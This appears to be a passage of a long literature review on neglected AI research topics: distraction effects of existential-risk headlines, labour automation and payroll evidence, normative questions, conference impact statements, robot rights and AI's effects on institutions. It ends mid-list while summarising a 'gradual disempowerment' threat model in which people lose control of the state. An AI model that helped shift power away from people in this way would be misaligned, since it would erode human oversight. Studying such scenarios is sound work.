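The charge of distraction is partly about public attention, which experiments can test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content rather than tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

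The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. They did not make people think AI was less capable of causing present harms; if anything, that rating rose slightly in the first experiment. In the third experiment, people rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read.

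One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many hypotheses they were testing. The larger third experiment found a slight change in the opposite direction that could easily have been chance. The drop was therefore probably a fluke, though another failure to replicate it would make that more certain.

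Five headlines are also little exposure compared with years of news coverage, and the experiments did not measure how attention changes over months. When the University of Zurich announced the study, Hoes cautiously concluded that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

More importantly for academic research, Hoes and Gilardi tested members of the public rather than researchers, reviewers or funders. A survey respondent can start to worry about extinction without worrying less about biased hiring software. But a doctoral student who spends four years on deceptive models can't spend those years on hiring software, and a grant for one topic uses money that could have funded the other.

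## Labour automation

Labour markets are among the most studied subjects in economists' research on AI, but very few papers at AI conferences examine what AI does to jobs. Labour automation is therefore neglected mostly by AI researchers. Economists neglect a narrower question, which is what would happen to work if AI became far more capable than it is now.

### Work as a subject in computing

Silva and Oduro count 58 papers on "labor and data work", or 1.4% of the 4,226 ethics papers. Their scheme groups these with papers on community-centred design and the Global South, so many are probably about data labellers and not about people whose jobs AI takes over. Outsiders can't check this yet, because Silva and Oduro plan to release the labelled papers only once a publisher accepts their article. The 33 papers on "environmental and societal impact" may also include some research on automation.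 Even if all 91 papers were about automation, which is very unlikely, they would make up only 0.13% of the papers at the ten conferences. None of the 19 safety topics is about work, although they include the welfare of AI systems.

The ten conferences do not include CHI or the other large conferences on human–computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers. HCI researchers also held their fourth annual symposium on work in 2025. Including these meetings in the count would almost certainly add more research on labour.

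Some people at those meetings think their research has little effect on what companies build. In *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap*, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) draw on their earlier analysis of 24,758 AI patents from about a decade, most of which were better suited to replacing workers than to collaborating with them. The patents were concentrated on tasks that one person does alone, and few covered tasks that people do together. AI patents cite only 13.4% of the papers from the main HCI conferences, compared with 25% in fields such as computer vision.

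Constantinides and Quercia suggest four reasons: tools that help people are harder to design than tools that replace them, HCI researchers have never had much influence on industry, most inventors are men who may prize efficiency and control, and cutting labour costs pays off quickly. The last reason is the most convincing. To support the first, they cite a study of materials scientists that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) disowned in May 2025, saying it had no confidence in the data.

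Patents are also an uncertain guide to what happens to jobs. A patent for the automatic analysis of heart scans counts as automation here, but a hospital might use the invention to let the same number of radiologists see more patients.

A complaint about AI ethics came from the Oxford Internet Institute, shortly before ChatGPT. Cole, Cant and colleagues (2022), in *Politics by Automatic Means?*, argued that researchers had paid plenty of attention to biased hiring and to surveillance at work, but little to job quality and working conditions. AI ethics, they wrote, dealt with people "as citizens and consumers, but not as workers". They searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for "AI ethics" and got 2,922 results. Adding "work" to the search reduced these to 1,321, of which 309 were in the social sciences. Of those 309, they found that 58 discussed work and employment. (It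 is a coincidence that Silva and Oduro also ended up with 58.)

Dividing 58 by 2,922 gives 2%, but this is not a reliable estimate of the share of AI ethics research about work, because Cole and colleagues set the computing papers aside before they looked closely. "Work" is also a poor search term, since academics often write "this work" and "previous work". Better evidence comes from their comparison of four official sets of AI principles, from the OECD, UNESCO, the European Parliament and the US president. The American set had no specific discussion of work. The OECD and UNESCO sets mentioned labour rights and the need for new skills, though mostly as matters for governments. The European Parliament's set only noted concern about the labour market and listed workers as one of nine groups with a stake in AI.

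Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) similarly argue in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* that safety researchers concentrate too much on harmful content, manipulation and existential risks, when the greatest immediate risk may be the disruption of people's working lives. In standard economic theory, people can roughly predict their lifetime earnings, so they borrow when young, save in middle age and spend their savings in retirement. They also argue that if AI makes careers unpredictable, people have to plan around their current income and save more in case they lose it. Workers could therefore be worse off long before AI replaces anyone in their workplace.

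Hazra and colleagues also tie work to the usual concerns of safety research, arguing that people have some control over a society because it needs their labour and could lose part of that control if it no longer does. This is a good reason to count labour as a safety topic, but it is less clear what safety researchers should do about it. Most of the recommendations are for governments, such as supporting displaced workers and creating a licensing system that pays people for the use of their work as training data. Machine-learning researchers could most easily take up the recommendation to improve detection and watermarking of AI-generated content.

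The evidence in these complaints often comes from economists. Hazra and colleagues cite a finding that weekly job posts for writing and coding on an online labour market fell by 21%, relative to posts for manual jobs, after the release of ChatGPT. Constantinides and Quercia describe an experiment led by the MIT economist Nikhil Agarwal, in which an AI tool was at least as accurate as nearly two-thirds of the radiologists but did not improve their diagnoses. The radiologists often overrode the tool's confident predictions and relied on its uncertain ones. HCI researchers study this kind of behaviour, so there is no obvious reason for only economists to work on the subject.

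### What economists write about AI

The broadest survey of economists' research on AI is *Mapping the Landscape of the Economics of AI Literature*, an article in the Journal of Economic Surveys. It sorts more than 4,600 academic papers using a topic model, a statistical method that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together. The research concentrates on AI in supply chains, on labour markets and on large language models, especially since the release of ChatGPT.

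The survey also compares the papers with national AI strategies and laws, to see whether researchers study what governments say they care about. It finds gaps in research on measuring economic growth due to AI, on industrial policy, and on the economic effects of regulation that sorts AI systems by risk. There is also little research on global governance and on how privacy laws affect competition. The comparison relies on governments' stated priorities, which may not be the right ones, and it cannot identify neglected topics that governments have also overlooked.

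The topic "labour markets" includes both studies of how many firms advertise for machine-learning skills and models of an economy in which machines do nearly all the work. A topic with many papers can therefore still contain very little research on some of its most important questions.

### Canaries in the payroll data

The best-known recent example of what economists can measure is "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford first released in August 2025. They use records from ADP, a payroll company that pays one in six American workers, to see whether employment has changed most in the jobs that AI could affect most.

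To measure how "exposed" each job is to AI, researchers list its tasks and judge how well AI can do each one (Chandar, 2026, *AI and Labor Market Trends*). Mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders rank among the most exposed. The researchers then divide occupations into five groups by exposure and track monthly employment in each group, separately for different ages.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) summarises the August 2026 revision, which finds no widespread job loss across the economy. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, while employment in the three least exposed groups grew by about 10%. Employment in the most exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown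 at the same rate as in the least exposed. A year earlier the gap was 15%.

Roughly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of the more exposed jobs have disappeared. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Payroll records show that employment fell mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. The declines are concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising in jobs where people mostly use it to help with their own work. So far pay has changed less than employment.

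Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their patterns descriptive, which leaves open whether AI caused any of them. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education. Some of the trends began before many people were using generative AI, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. When they allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring, the results keep the same direction but depend more on the details of the method.

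Other evidence is mixed:

- The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, or SIEPR, reports that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young, exposed workers in the United States and Britain.
- A study by Tucker of the US Census Bureau found a 12.4% fall in employment among exposed workers aged 22 to 24, but attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy.
- Johnston and Makridis, whom the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites in a research note, found that sectors more exposed to AI had gained jobs, using data through 2024.
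- In Denmark, a decline in young people's employment was not concentrated in workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI, which is awkward for anyone who blames AI for it.

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, describes AI's effects on the labour market so far as small and somewhat mixed. That seems accurate for the average worker. The gap for young workers is harder to dismiss, because it has kept widening well after interest rates peaked.

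### How much a finding of "no effect" rules out

Several studies have found no clear fall in employment in jobs exposed to AI, but *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) shows that AI could still have displaced some workers. American workers spent only 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, and they reported that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. Even if employers had cut jobs in proportion to all the time saved, the total effect would have been small and hard to see in the statistics.

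Meng and Chen find that the data cannot rule out the possibility that every hour saved by AI reduced employment by an hour. An hour of work with AI saves about 0.36 of an hour, or 22 minutes. If all the saved time led to lower employment, the full effect would be a fall of about 0.36 for each unit of working time that people spend with AI. When Meng and Chen repeated an analysis by the Budget Lab at Yale, which had found no clear effect, they could not rule out a fall of up to 0.39. In a second comparison, the full effect would have been 0.35, and they could not rule out a fall of up to 0.45.

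This may not have happened, since the same data are also compatible with no effect. Meng and Chen assume, among other things, that employment responds to AI in the same way in every occupation, and they made some of their choices after seeing the results. The first comparison is also close enough that slightly better data could change the answer. Still, economists who find "no effect" when people use AI for about one working hour in twenty have learned little about a period when people might use it for half their working hours.

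### Today's jobs and transformative AI

The payroll study compares jobs that are more exposed to AI with jobs that are less exposed, which only works while there are plenty of jobs that AI has barely affected. If AI could do most office work, people who lost their jobs would look for work in the remaining occupations and could push down wages there too. A small gap between the two groups might then hide a large fall in both. To study transformative AI, economists therefore have to model an economy that does not exist yet.

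*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), for example, models how AI could affect output, wages and unemployment in the United States up to 2030. In the model, AI takes over a growing share of cognitive work, which raises productivity but forces some workers to look for jobs in other occupations. Users can choose how fast AI improves. With modest progress, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy grows by 15% a year, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%.

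These outcomes are so far apart that the model clearly can't be used to predict what will happen. Most of the difference depends on how quickly AI improves, which economists have to guess or take from other sources. They can contribute by working out how the outcome depends on that speed, for example how much unemployment a given pace of automation would cause if displaced workers take a long time to find new jobs.

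*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists nine "Grand Challenges" for economists: growth, innovation, income distribution, who holds the power to make decisions, economic rivalry between countries, the flow of information, safety, people's well-being, and the transition to transformative AI. Jobs are not listed separately, but they come into several of these challenges, particularly income distribution and the transition, because a person without work may lose income, influence and a sense of purpose. The same three economists edited *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2026), a volume from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American non-profit research organisation.

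In July 2026 the three organised a public statement with Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it at first, including 16 Nobel laureates (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). The signatories say that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with large-scale job losses among the risks. They say that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand these changes and to steer AI so that it complements people (full text in Lichtenberg, *We are driving in the fog*, 2026).

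Two days later the list was approaching 2,000 names, including Paul Krugman on the left and Niall Ferguson on the right, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate well known for his doubts about AI's effect on productivity, also signed. The breadth is impressive, but it was easier to achieve because the warnings about AI's power and its economic effects are worded with "may" and "could". Signing also commits nobody to changing what they study.

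The number of economists who work on transformative AI is unknown and probably much smaller. The same few people keep appearing, and several now work outside universities. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) recounts that Korinek moved from studying financial crises to AI in 2015 and now leads research at Anthropic. He is on leave from the University of Virginia. The scenarios come from the Anthropic Institute, so some of the most ambitious work on AI and jobs comes from a company that sells the technology.

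### Reasons for caution, and some replies

Economists have reason to be careful, partly because they lack data. Carollo and colleagues report that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Researchers also disagree about which jobs are exposed. Lichtenberg describes how Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure. Two use records of chatbot use, while the others rely on expert judgments, ChatGPT's own ratings or job adverts. The measures differ most on the jobs that people worry about most, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. Khanna (2026), in *Now you see it, now you don't*, reports that the Nobel laureate Michael Spence doubts better measurement will be enough and thinks the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in the statistics.

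Forecasts of automation also have a poor record. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. By 2023, more Americans had jobs than in 2013. Frey and Osborne were estimating what machines could do, but many readers took the figure as a prediction of unemployment. Economists have a theory that such predictions fail because automation tends to create new tasks that people do better than machines.

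Korinek replies that earlier technologies gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them only a few years, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". The theory of new tasks explains why people found other work after earlier waves of automation, but it depends on people still doing some things better, or at least more cheaply, than machines. Whether that would be true of transformative AI is the question under study. Past forecasts are a good reason to doubt anyone who gives a date, but a weaker reason to leave the subject alone, since economists regularly study financial crises that they can't predict.

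Journals are another obstacle, because a study of one year's chatbots can easily take two years to get through peer review, and by then few people use those chatbots. Economists partly avoid this delay by posting working papers. The August 2026 revision of the payroll study includes data from June, and its authors also update an online dashboard every month. Working papers get results to readers quickly, but young economists still need journal articles to get jobs, and a theoretical paper about an economy that doesn't exist is a risky choice for them.

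The risk is partly social. In the blog post *Economists, mobilize*, joelbkr, a former economist who works with Cunningham, tells economists that the problem is important enough to justify "colleagues thinking you're a crank". He says he knows tenured professors at leading departments who agree with him in private. This is one man's report, but scientists in other fields have described similar unwritten rules when asked about research they avoided.

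joelbkr accuses academic economists of "dropping the ball", and he would not be satisfied if more of them studied jobs. He wants them to work out how soon AI could greatly speed up AI research, what would follow, and how governments should respond. Studies of "yesterday's AI" are not a priority for him, and he considers labour important mainly where it affects how much AI companies will be able to produce. A young economist who took his advice would move into the economics of transformative AI and might hardly write about employment at all.

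## Normative questions

An economist who tells colleagues to study something else is making a normative claim, and they can ask for his reasons. Few AI conference papers openly make such claims. Of the 69,290 papers that Silva and Oduro examined, 313 were mainly about the normative or philosophical foundations of AI. Many of the others depend on some view of what is good or fair but include no defense of it.

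### Using a value and arguing for it

Suppose nine in ten nurses in a country are women, and a language model calls the nurse "she" in 90% of its stories. Researchers retrain the model until the figure is 50% and report a better bias score. They are relying on a value judgment that a model should not link jobs to one sex. To defend it, they would have to explain why 50% is a better target than 90%, which matches the actual share of nurses who are women. If the retrained model gets worse at other tasks, they would also have to say how much accuracy is worth giving up. They can't answer either question with the bias score, because it only measures the distance to a target that somebody has already chosen.

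Alignment researchers run into the same problem when people disagree about what a model should do. For example, a patient might ask a chatbot about his chances of surviving cancer. The developer shows 100 people two possible answers. Sixty prefer the one that gives the survival rate straight away, and 40 prefer the one that first asks whether he wants to know. In a common training method, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to score well with that model. The blunt answer scores higher, so with enough training the chatbot will give it nearly every time, and the preference of the other 40 people will have almost no effect.

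Other rules would produce different chatbots. If the 60 care slightly (say, 1 point each) and the 40 care a great deal (5 points each), a rule that adds up the points favours asking first, by 200 to 60. The developer could also count only the votes of people who have had cancer, or let each patient decide. With a third answer, such as "talk to your doctor", majorities might prefer the first answer to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, so voting would produce no winner. Collecting more ratings would show more precisely how people disagree, but not which rule is right.

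Researchers don't have to defend every value they use. Someone testing a cancer drug can assume that cancer is bad. They need to argue for a value when people disagree about it, or when acting on it means giving up something else they care about, and both are true of the chatbot.

The 313 papers on normative foundations make up 7.4% of ethics research, the fourth-largest share among Silva and Oduro's 20 ethics categories, after privacy and two kinds of fairness. This share is an imperfect measure of how often researchers argue for a value, because it excludes arguments in papers on other topics and may include papers that describe moral views without defending any. The language model that sorted the papers also recorded which ones relied on argument alone. That would be a better measure, but Silva and Oduro don't include it in the shares they publish.

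### The broader impact statements of 2020

In 2020 the NeurIPS programme chairs required every paper to include a section on its broader impact, covering both good and bad effects on society. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021), which collected all 1,898 statements from the accepted papers, reports that the chairs wanted researchers to consider "potential nefarious uses" as well as beneficial ones. The section did not count towards the page limit, and researchers doing very theoretical work could write that it did not apply. Reviewers could flag a paper for a team of ethics experts.

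The average statement was 169 words long, or about seven sentences. The shortest was "Not applicable". OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3 won a best-paper award and had the longest statement, at 4,337 words. The statement discussed misuse, fairness and energy use, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis.

| Subject area | Authors opted out | Average length in words |
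|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 10% | 169 |

To find the opt-outs, Ashurst and colleagues counted every statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter ones. They found 74 of these ambiguous and classified 45 of them as opt-outs. Different decisions on those 74 would have given an opt-out rate between 7% and 11%, so the estimate is fairly reliable. Three-quarters of the theory papers included a statement although their authors could skip it, more than one might have expected.

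The quality of the statements is harder to judge. Ashurst and colleagues found an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative" per statement. The measure is crude, as they acknowledge, but it agrees with a closer reading of 300 statements, in which Nanayakkara and colleagues found that some authors mentioned no harm. In a separate survey, the vast majority of authors said they had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half had spent less than one. About 16% had asked someone outside their team for help.

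Authors also interpreted the task in different ways. Some described only effects on their own technical field, and some considered only immediate consequences. Others may have confused the statement with the "broader impacts" section of a grant application, where researchers are supposed to advertise the benefits of their work.

In the sample of 300, 24% of statements dealt with bias, 21% with robustness and reliability, 19% with privacy and 6% with labour. Papers mainly about labour make up less than 0.1% of those at the main conferences. The two labour figures aren't comparable, because writing a sentence about jobs takes far less work than studying them. Still, some authors evidently knew that AI could affect jobs but studied other topics.

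These statements mostly predict consequences, as the rule called for, rather than make normative arguments. An author who writes that a method could help governments spy on people is making a prediction and relying on the reader to disapprove. The rule did not require authors to discuss whether anyone should build the method anyway. Authors also wrote their statements after finishing the research, when it was too late to choose a different topic.

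Ashurst and colleagues attribute much of the weakness to incentives. Authors had to write something, but it did not have to be good, and they gained little from putting effort into it. They also had little guidance, so one year was too short to show what the requirement could achieve.

### From a section to a checklist

The chairs of the 2021 conference replaced the section with a checklist after one year, having concluded that authors wanted both more guidance and more flexibility. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explain in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that the new form covered reproducibility and research ethics as well as harm to society. Authors could answer "no" without risking rejection for it, and reviewers were to reward those who were open about possible harm.

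Any discussion of harm now had to fit within the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine. They encouraged authors to use the extra page for societal impacts, but Ashurst and colleagues point out that authors could use it for something else. Half a page on surveillance takes up space that could go to another experiment, and most authors probably expect reviewers to prefer the experiment.

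In 2026 NeurIPS still requires the checklist but not a separate section. One question asks whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a paper on statistical methods, answers "No" because it briefly mentions a benefit, less "p-hacking" (adjusting an analysis until the result looks significant), but does not address any negative effects. This answer is honest and acceptable under the rules.

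ICML requires a separate impact statement but supplies two sentences that authors may copy if their work raises only familiar issues. These state that the work has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for the language-processing conferences, based its checklist largely on the NeurIPS one and expects authors to discuss possible effects on society in the paper. Since 2025, accepted papers have also had to include the completed checklist as an appendix, as announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (ACL Rolling Review, 2025).

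*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025), a review of one small field, calls the NeurIPS checklist "long and tedious" and blames it for making researchers think of ethics as bureaucracy. It proposes that conferences collect ethics statements a week before papers are due, so that authors do not write them as an afterthought. That would probably improve the statements, but a week before the deadline is too late to change the research.

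### Moral status and robot rights

A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake, as most people think a dog's do. Hardly anyone at the AI conferences writes about whether AI systems could have moral status. Silva and Oduro assigned one of 2,182 safety papers to "AI welfare", and the tracker of papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR lists two out of 2,328. The true numbers are probably a little higher, because both counts include this category only under safety. For example, "Robot rights? Let's talk about human welfare instead", which Birhane and van Dijk presented at AIES in 2020, would more likely count as ethics.

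Philosophers discuss the subject at greater length in journals such as Ethics and Information Technology and the Journal of Consciousness Studies. Some think a machine would need certain properties, such as consciousness, before anyone owed it anything. Others argue that if a machine might be able to suffer, people should avoid mistreating it even before they are sure. Others think moral status depends more on how people and machines live together than on what goes on inside the machine.

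Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026) worry in *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* that this debate draws attention away from people whom biased software already harms. They answer the argument for caution by arguing that machine suffering is uncertain, while discrimination by hiring and policing software is well documented. They compared two sets of publications to measure the imbalance.

| | Robot rights and moral status | Bias mitigation |
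|---|---|---|
| Publications | 9,694 | 8,769 |
| Different grants | 1,384 | 3,808 |
| Policy documents | 136 | 902 |
| Grants per 100 publications | 14 | 43 |
| Policy documents per 100 publications | 1.4 | 10.3 |

These figures are hard to rely on because Karthikeyan and Boudourides do not name the databases they searched, their search terms or the years they covered. "Moral status" is a standard expression in debates about animals and embryos, so a search that did not also require a word like "robot" would return much of the bioethics literature. A search for "bias mitigation" could miss studies that document discrimination without proposing a remedy. If even one in ten of the robot-rights publications were about something else, there would be more publications on bias mitigation than on robot rights.

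Even at face value, the counts don't support the argument well. Karthikeyan and Boudourides call research on harm to people "comparatively underfunded", yet in their data bias research has three times as many grants per publication and seven times as many policy documents. They see a blind spot in the mismatch between academics, who write about the two subjects equally often, and funders and governments, who do far more about bias. A simpler reading is that funders and governments already consider bias more urgent. Some difference in grants would also exist even if funders had no preference, because philosophers can write an article without a grant more easily than a team can audit a hiring system without one. Karthikeyan and Boudourides accept that the figures do not show one subject displacing the other.

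The comparison does support the more modest conclusion that AI conferences neglect moral status, although scholarship as a whole does not. Even if nine-tenths of the 9,694 publications were irrelevant, more than 900 would remain, compared with one or two conference papers.

### Whether conferences are the right place

The case for publishing normative arguments at AI conferences is that the people who attend make the decisions that these arguments are about. Whoever builds the cancer chatbot has to choose a rule for combining 100 people's votes, and may never read a philosophy journal. Conferences also take moral positions. For example, NeurIPS does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Researchers who think this rule is too strict or too lenient need somewhere to publish their arguments.

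ICML accepts such arguments as position papers, which it handles separately from ordinary submissions. Authors must state their position in the title and answer credible opponents in a section called "Alternative Views". Ordinary papers must support their claims with reproducible experiments or sound theoretical analysis. An argument about whose preferences should count might pass as theoretical analysis, but a reviewer used to proofs could easily disagree. In the main track at NeurIPS, authors choose among five types of contribution, and a moral argument would probably have to go under "General".

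Critics can reply that conference reviewers are the wrong judges. A reviewer who can find the mistake in a proof may not notice that a moral argument repeats one that philosophers answered decades ago. Papers of eight or nine pages also leave little room for objections. Markus and colleagues note that many computer scientists say they are unsure how to deal with ethical questions, partly because they have had little training in them. Help from other disciplines has also become scarcer. Teams with social scientists or humanities scholars produced 25.7% of the societally oriented sentences in AI papers in 2014 and 3.8% in 2024.

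Another reason for caution is that researchers may concentrate on risks that do not threaten their organisation's interests, as Ashurst and colleagues suggest. Nearly 39% of the NeurIPS papers from 2020 had at least one author from a company. A company's staff can argue honestly about whose preferences its chatbot should follow, but people outside the company should also take part in that debate.

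Drawing on Birhane and colleagues, Silva and Oduro object that Western philosophy often treats ethical concerns as speculative problems with universal answers. If so, sending normative questions to philosophy journals would do little for the people an AI system harms. This is a fair criticism of some philosophy, but it is itself a normative argument that a philosopher could make.

The best place to study a normative question probably depends on how much technical detail it involves. Philosophers can make progress on what gives a being moral status without knowing how a company trains its next model. With the cancer chatbot, a philosopher might show that patients should decide how much they hear, but an engineer would have to say whether a chatbot can find out what they want without asking a question that frightens them.

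## Effects of advanced AI on institutions

People often leave disagreements about what is right to institutions such as courts and parliaments. Advanced AI may change these institutions at the same time as people rely on them to make decisions about AI. Papers on this effect are rare at the main AI conferences, and much of the discussion takes place in political science, in law and at research institutes.

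### When AI does much of the work

Suppose a court has a five-year backlog, and its judges start using AI to draft rulings. Each judge reads a draft for ten minutes and signs it. People get their rulings within months, which helps because a claim for unpaid wages is worth little after five years. But a judge who reads only the draft may not notice that it leaves out an argument. If the software leaves out the same kind of argument in every court, its supplier has in effect changed the law, possibly without knowing it.

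A government benefits officer can accept a form that arrives a day late because the applicant was in hospital. Software may make the same exception, but only if someone has instructed it to or it has learned to do so from past cases. If software replaced these officers, much of the power to make exceptions would pass from thousands of them to the few people who set up the system.

Advanced AI could make elections more or less competitive. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) imagines an American who would vote for a third-party candidate if 40% of the other voters agreed to do the same. AI might arrange such agreements among millions of people, which would weaken the two big parties. AI could also help a government persuade voters, or find and break up opposition groups.

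A newspaper could use AI to report on every council meeting in its region. But if readers then get their news from a chatbot, the paper may lose the income that pays for reporters who find out what councillors say in private. Universities might produce more research but be less able to judge its quality. In *The Science of Quantitative Social Science in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Argyle, Busby and Gubler describe tools that offer to design a study, search the literature, run the analysis and write the report. They expect researchers to produce more, but fear that people will lack good ways to tell whether the results add to knowledge.

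In each case the institution keeps its name and may even seem to work better, but power moves to someone else, who would often be the software supplier. The *Introduction* (2026) to a report on AI by a task force of American political scientists lists the "unprecedented power" of a few AI companies among the themes that recur across its chapters.

### Rules for AI and the effects of AI

People tend to use "AI governance" for research on both rules for AI, such as a law that makes courts disclose their use of it, and AI's effects, such as whether judges who work from AI drafts side with the government more often. Dafoe defined the term broadly enough to cover both. He contrasted AI safety, which deals with how to build AI, with governance, which deals with the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use it.

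Farrell (2026), in *AI as Governance*, wants political scientists to study how AI changes markets, bureaucracies and democracies, as well as how to govern AI. All three institutions condense information into something simpler that people can act on. A price condenses what buyers and sellers know, and an official category such as "disabled" condenses many different lives. AI can sort people into categories faster and more finely than any office. Farrell also suggests that language models, which condense an enormous amount of writing, may themselves become a form of governance. This is more speculative, because society does not yet coordinate through chatbots as it does through prices.

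AI's effects on institutions and institutions' regulation of AI influence each other. If members of parliament come to rely on AI to draft bills, they will presumably also rely on it to draft the bill that regulates AI.

### What the conference counts leave out

In Silva and Oduro's count for 2020 to 2025, 183 of the 4,226 ethics papers are mainly about governance and law. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 21 are about policy and governance and six are about strategy and forecasting. Together, these 210 papers make up 0.3% of all the papers the ten conferences accepted. The last column of the table is a guess based on the category names.

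| Category | Class | Papers | Probably about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation and standards | Ethics | 140 | Rules for AI |
| Public-sector AI | Ethics | 25 | Either |
| Anti-discrimination and rights law | Ethics | 18 | Rules for AI |
| Policy and governance | Safety | 21 | Rules for AI |
| Strategy and forecasting | Safety | 6 | Either |

If the guesses are right, 179 of the 210 papers are about rules, which leaves at most 31 about effects.

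None of the categories covers institutional effects directly, because Silva and Oduro sort papers by harm to people or by the dangers of highly capable systems. A parliament could lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted and no identifiable person was worse off. Institutional effects would fit best under "systemic risks", which the International AI Safety Report includes in its wider definition of safety. Silva and Oduro chose not to use that definition.

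Relevant papers may therefore be scattered across categories. A study of AI in courtrooms could count as public-sector AI or as research on whether people can contest a decision. A paper on software that summarises case law, with no mention of harm, would count as general machine learning. Adding the papers in the categories for misinformation, contestability, surveillance, and environmental and societal impact to the 210 papers gives 527, or 0.8% of the total. Most of those are surely about something else, so the true share is probably well below that, unless general machine learning contains many relevant papers.

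Silva and Oduro based their categories on earlier research agendas and lists of harms, so a subject that those sources overlooked was unlikely to get a category. Without one, the count can't show how little research the subject receives. Someone using the results to find neglected topics would see biorisk, with one paper, but not the effects of AI on courts.

### How AI could shift power

Dafoe wrote his agenda at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, at a time when he considered scholarly attention to the AI revolution "negligible". He divided the field into what AI will be able to do, how governments, firms and the public will compete over it, and which institutions would handle it best. He compared this to building a city, which requires knowing the price and strength of steel, dealing with quarrelling residents and developers, and drawing up a good plan.

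Dafoe describes how AI could strengthen dictators. People leave traces when they search the web, send emails or pass a camera, and AI could make it cheap for a government to work out from these traces what each person intends and whom they know. The government could then find its opponents early and disrupt them. With autonomous weapons, it would no longer need the consent of its officers, who have sometimes held leaders back by refusing to use force. Dafoe also lists developments that could help citizens, including personal AI advisers and encryption methods that let the police search data for evidence of crime without seeing the rest.

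AI surveillance may be harder than it sounds. Farrell cites unpublished research by E. Yang, who found that China's AI surveillance is poorly suited to predicting political trouble without data from other sources. Citizens censor themselves, so the data lack what the government most wants to know. This finding is only about surveillance, so it doesn't make autonomous weapons less worrying.

Only about two of the fifty-odd pages in Dafoe's agenda discuss forms of government. He also considered questions about domestic politics "generally less relevant" if artificial general intelligence arrived within ten years. Many of his readers prioritized extreme risks, and those who expected AI to advance quickly had a reason to work on other topics.

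Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a way for people to lose control of the state without any dictator or rebellious machine. Their full argument has six steps and also covers the economy and culture. Applied to the state, it goes roughly like this:

1. States depend on their citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and staff the offices. Governments therefore have to keep people fairly content, which has encouraged them to provide schools and political rights.
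2. AI takes over more of this work, and a growing part of tax revenue comes from the profits of AI systems.
3. Citizens can still vote and protest, but they have less to withhold, so ignoring them costs the government less.
4. States that keep people in charge fall behind those that don't, so competition pushes all of them to hand over more.
5. Some remedies make the problem worse. If the state supports people out of AI profits, they depend on the state while it no longer depends on them.

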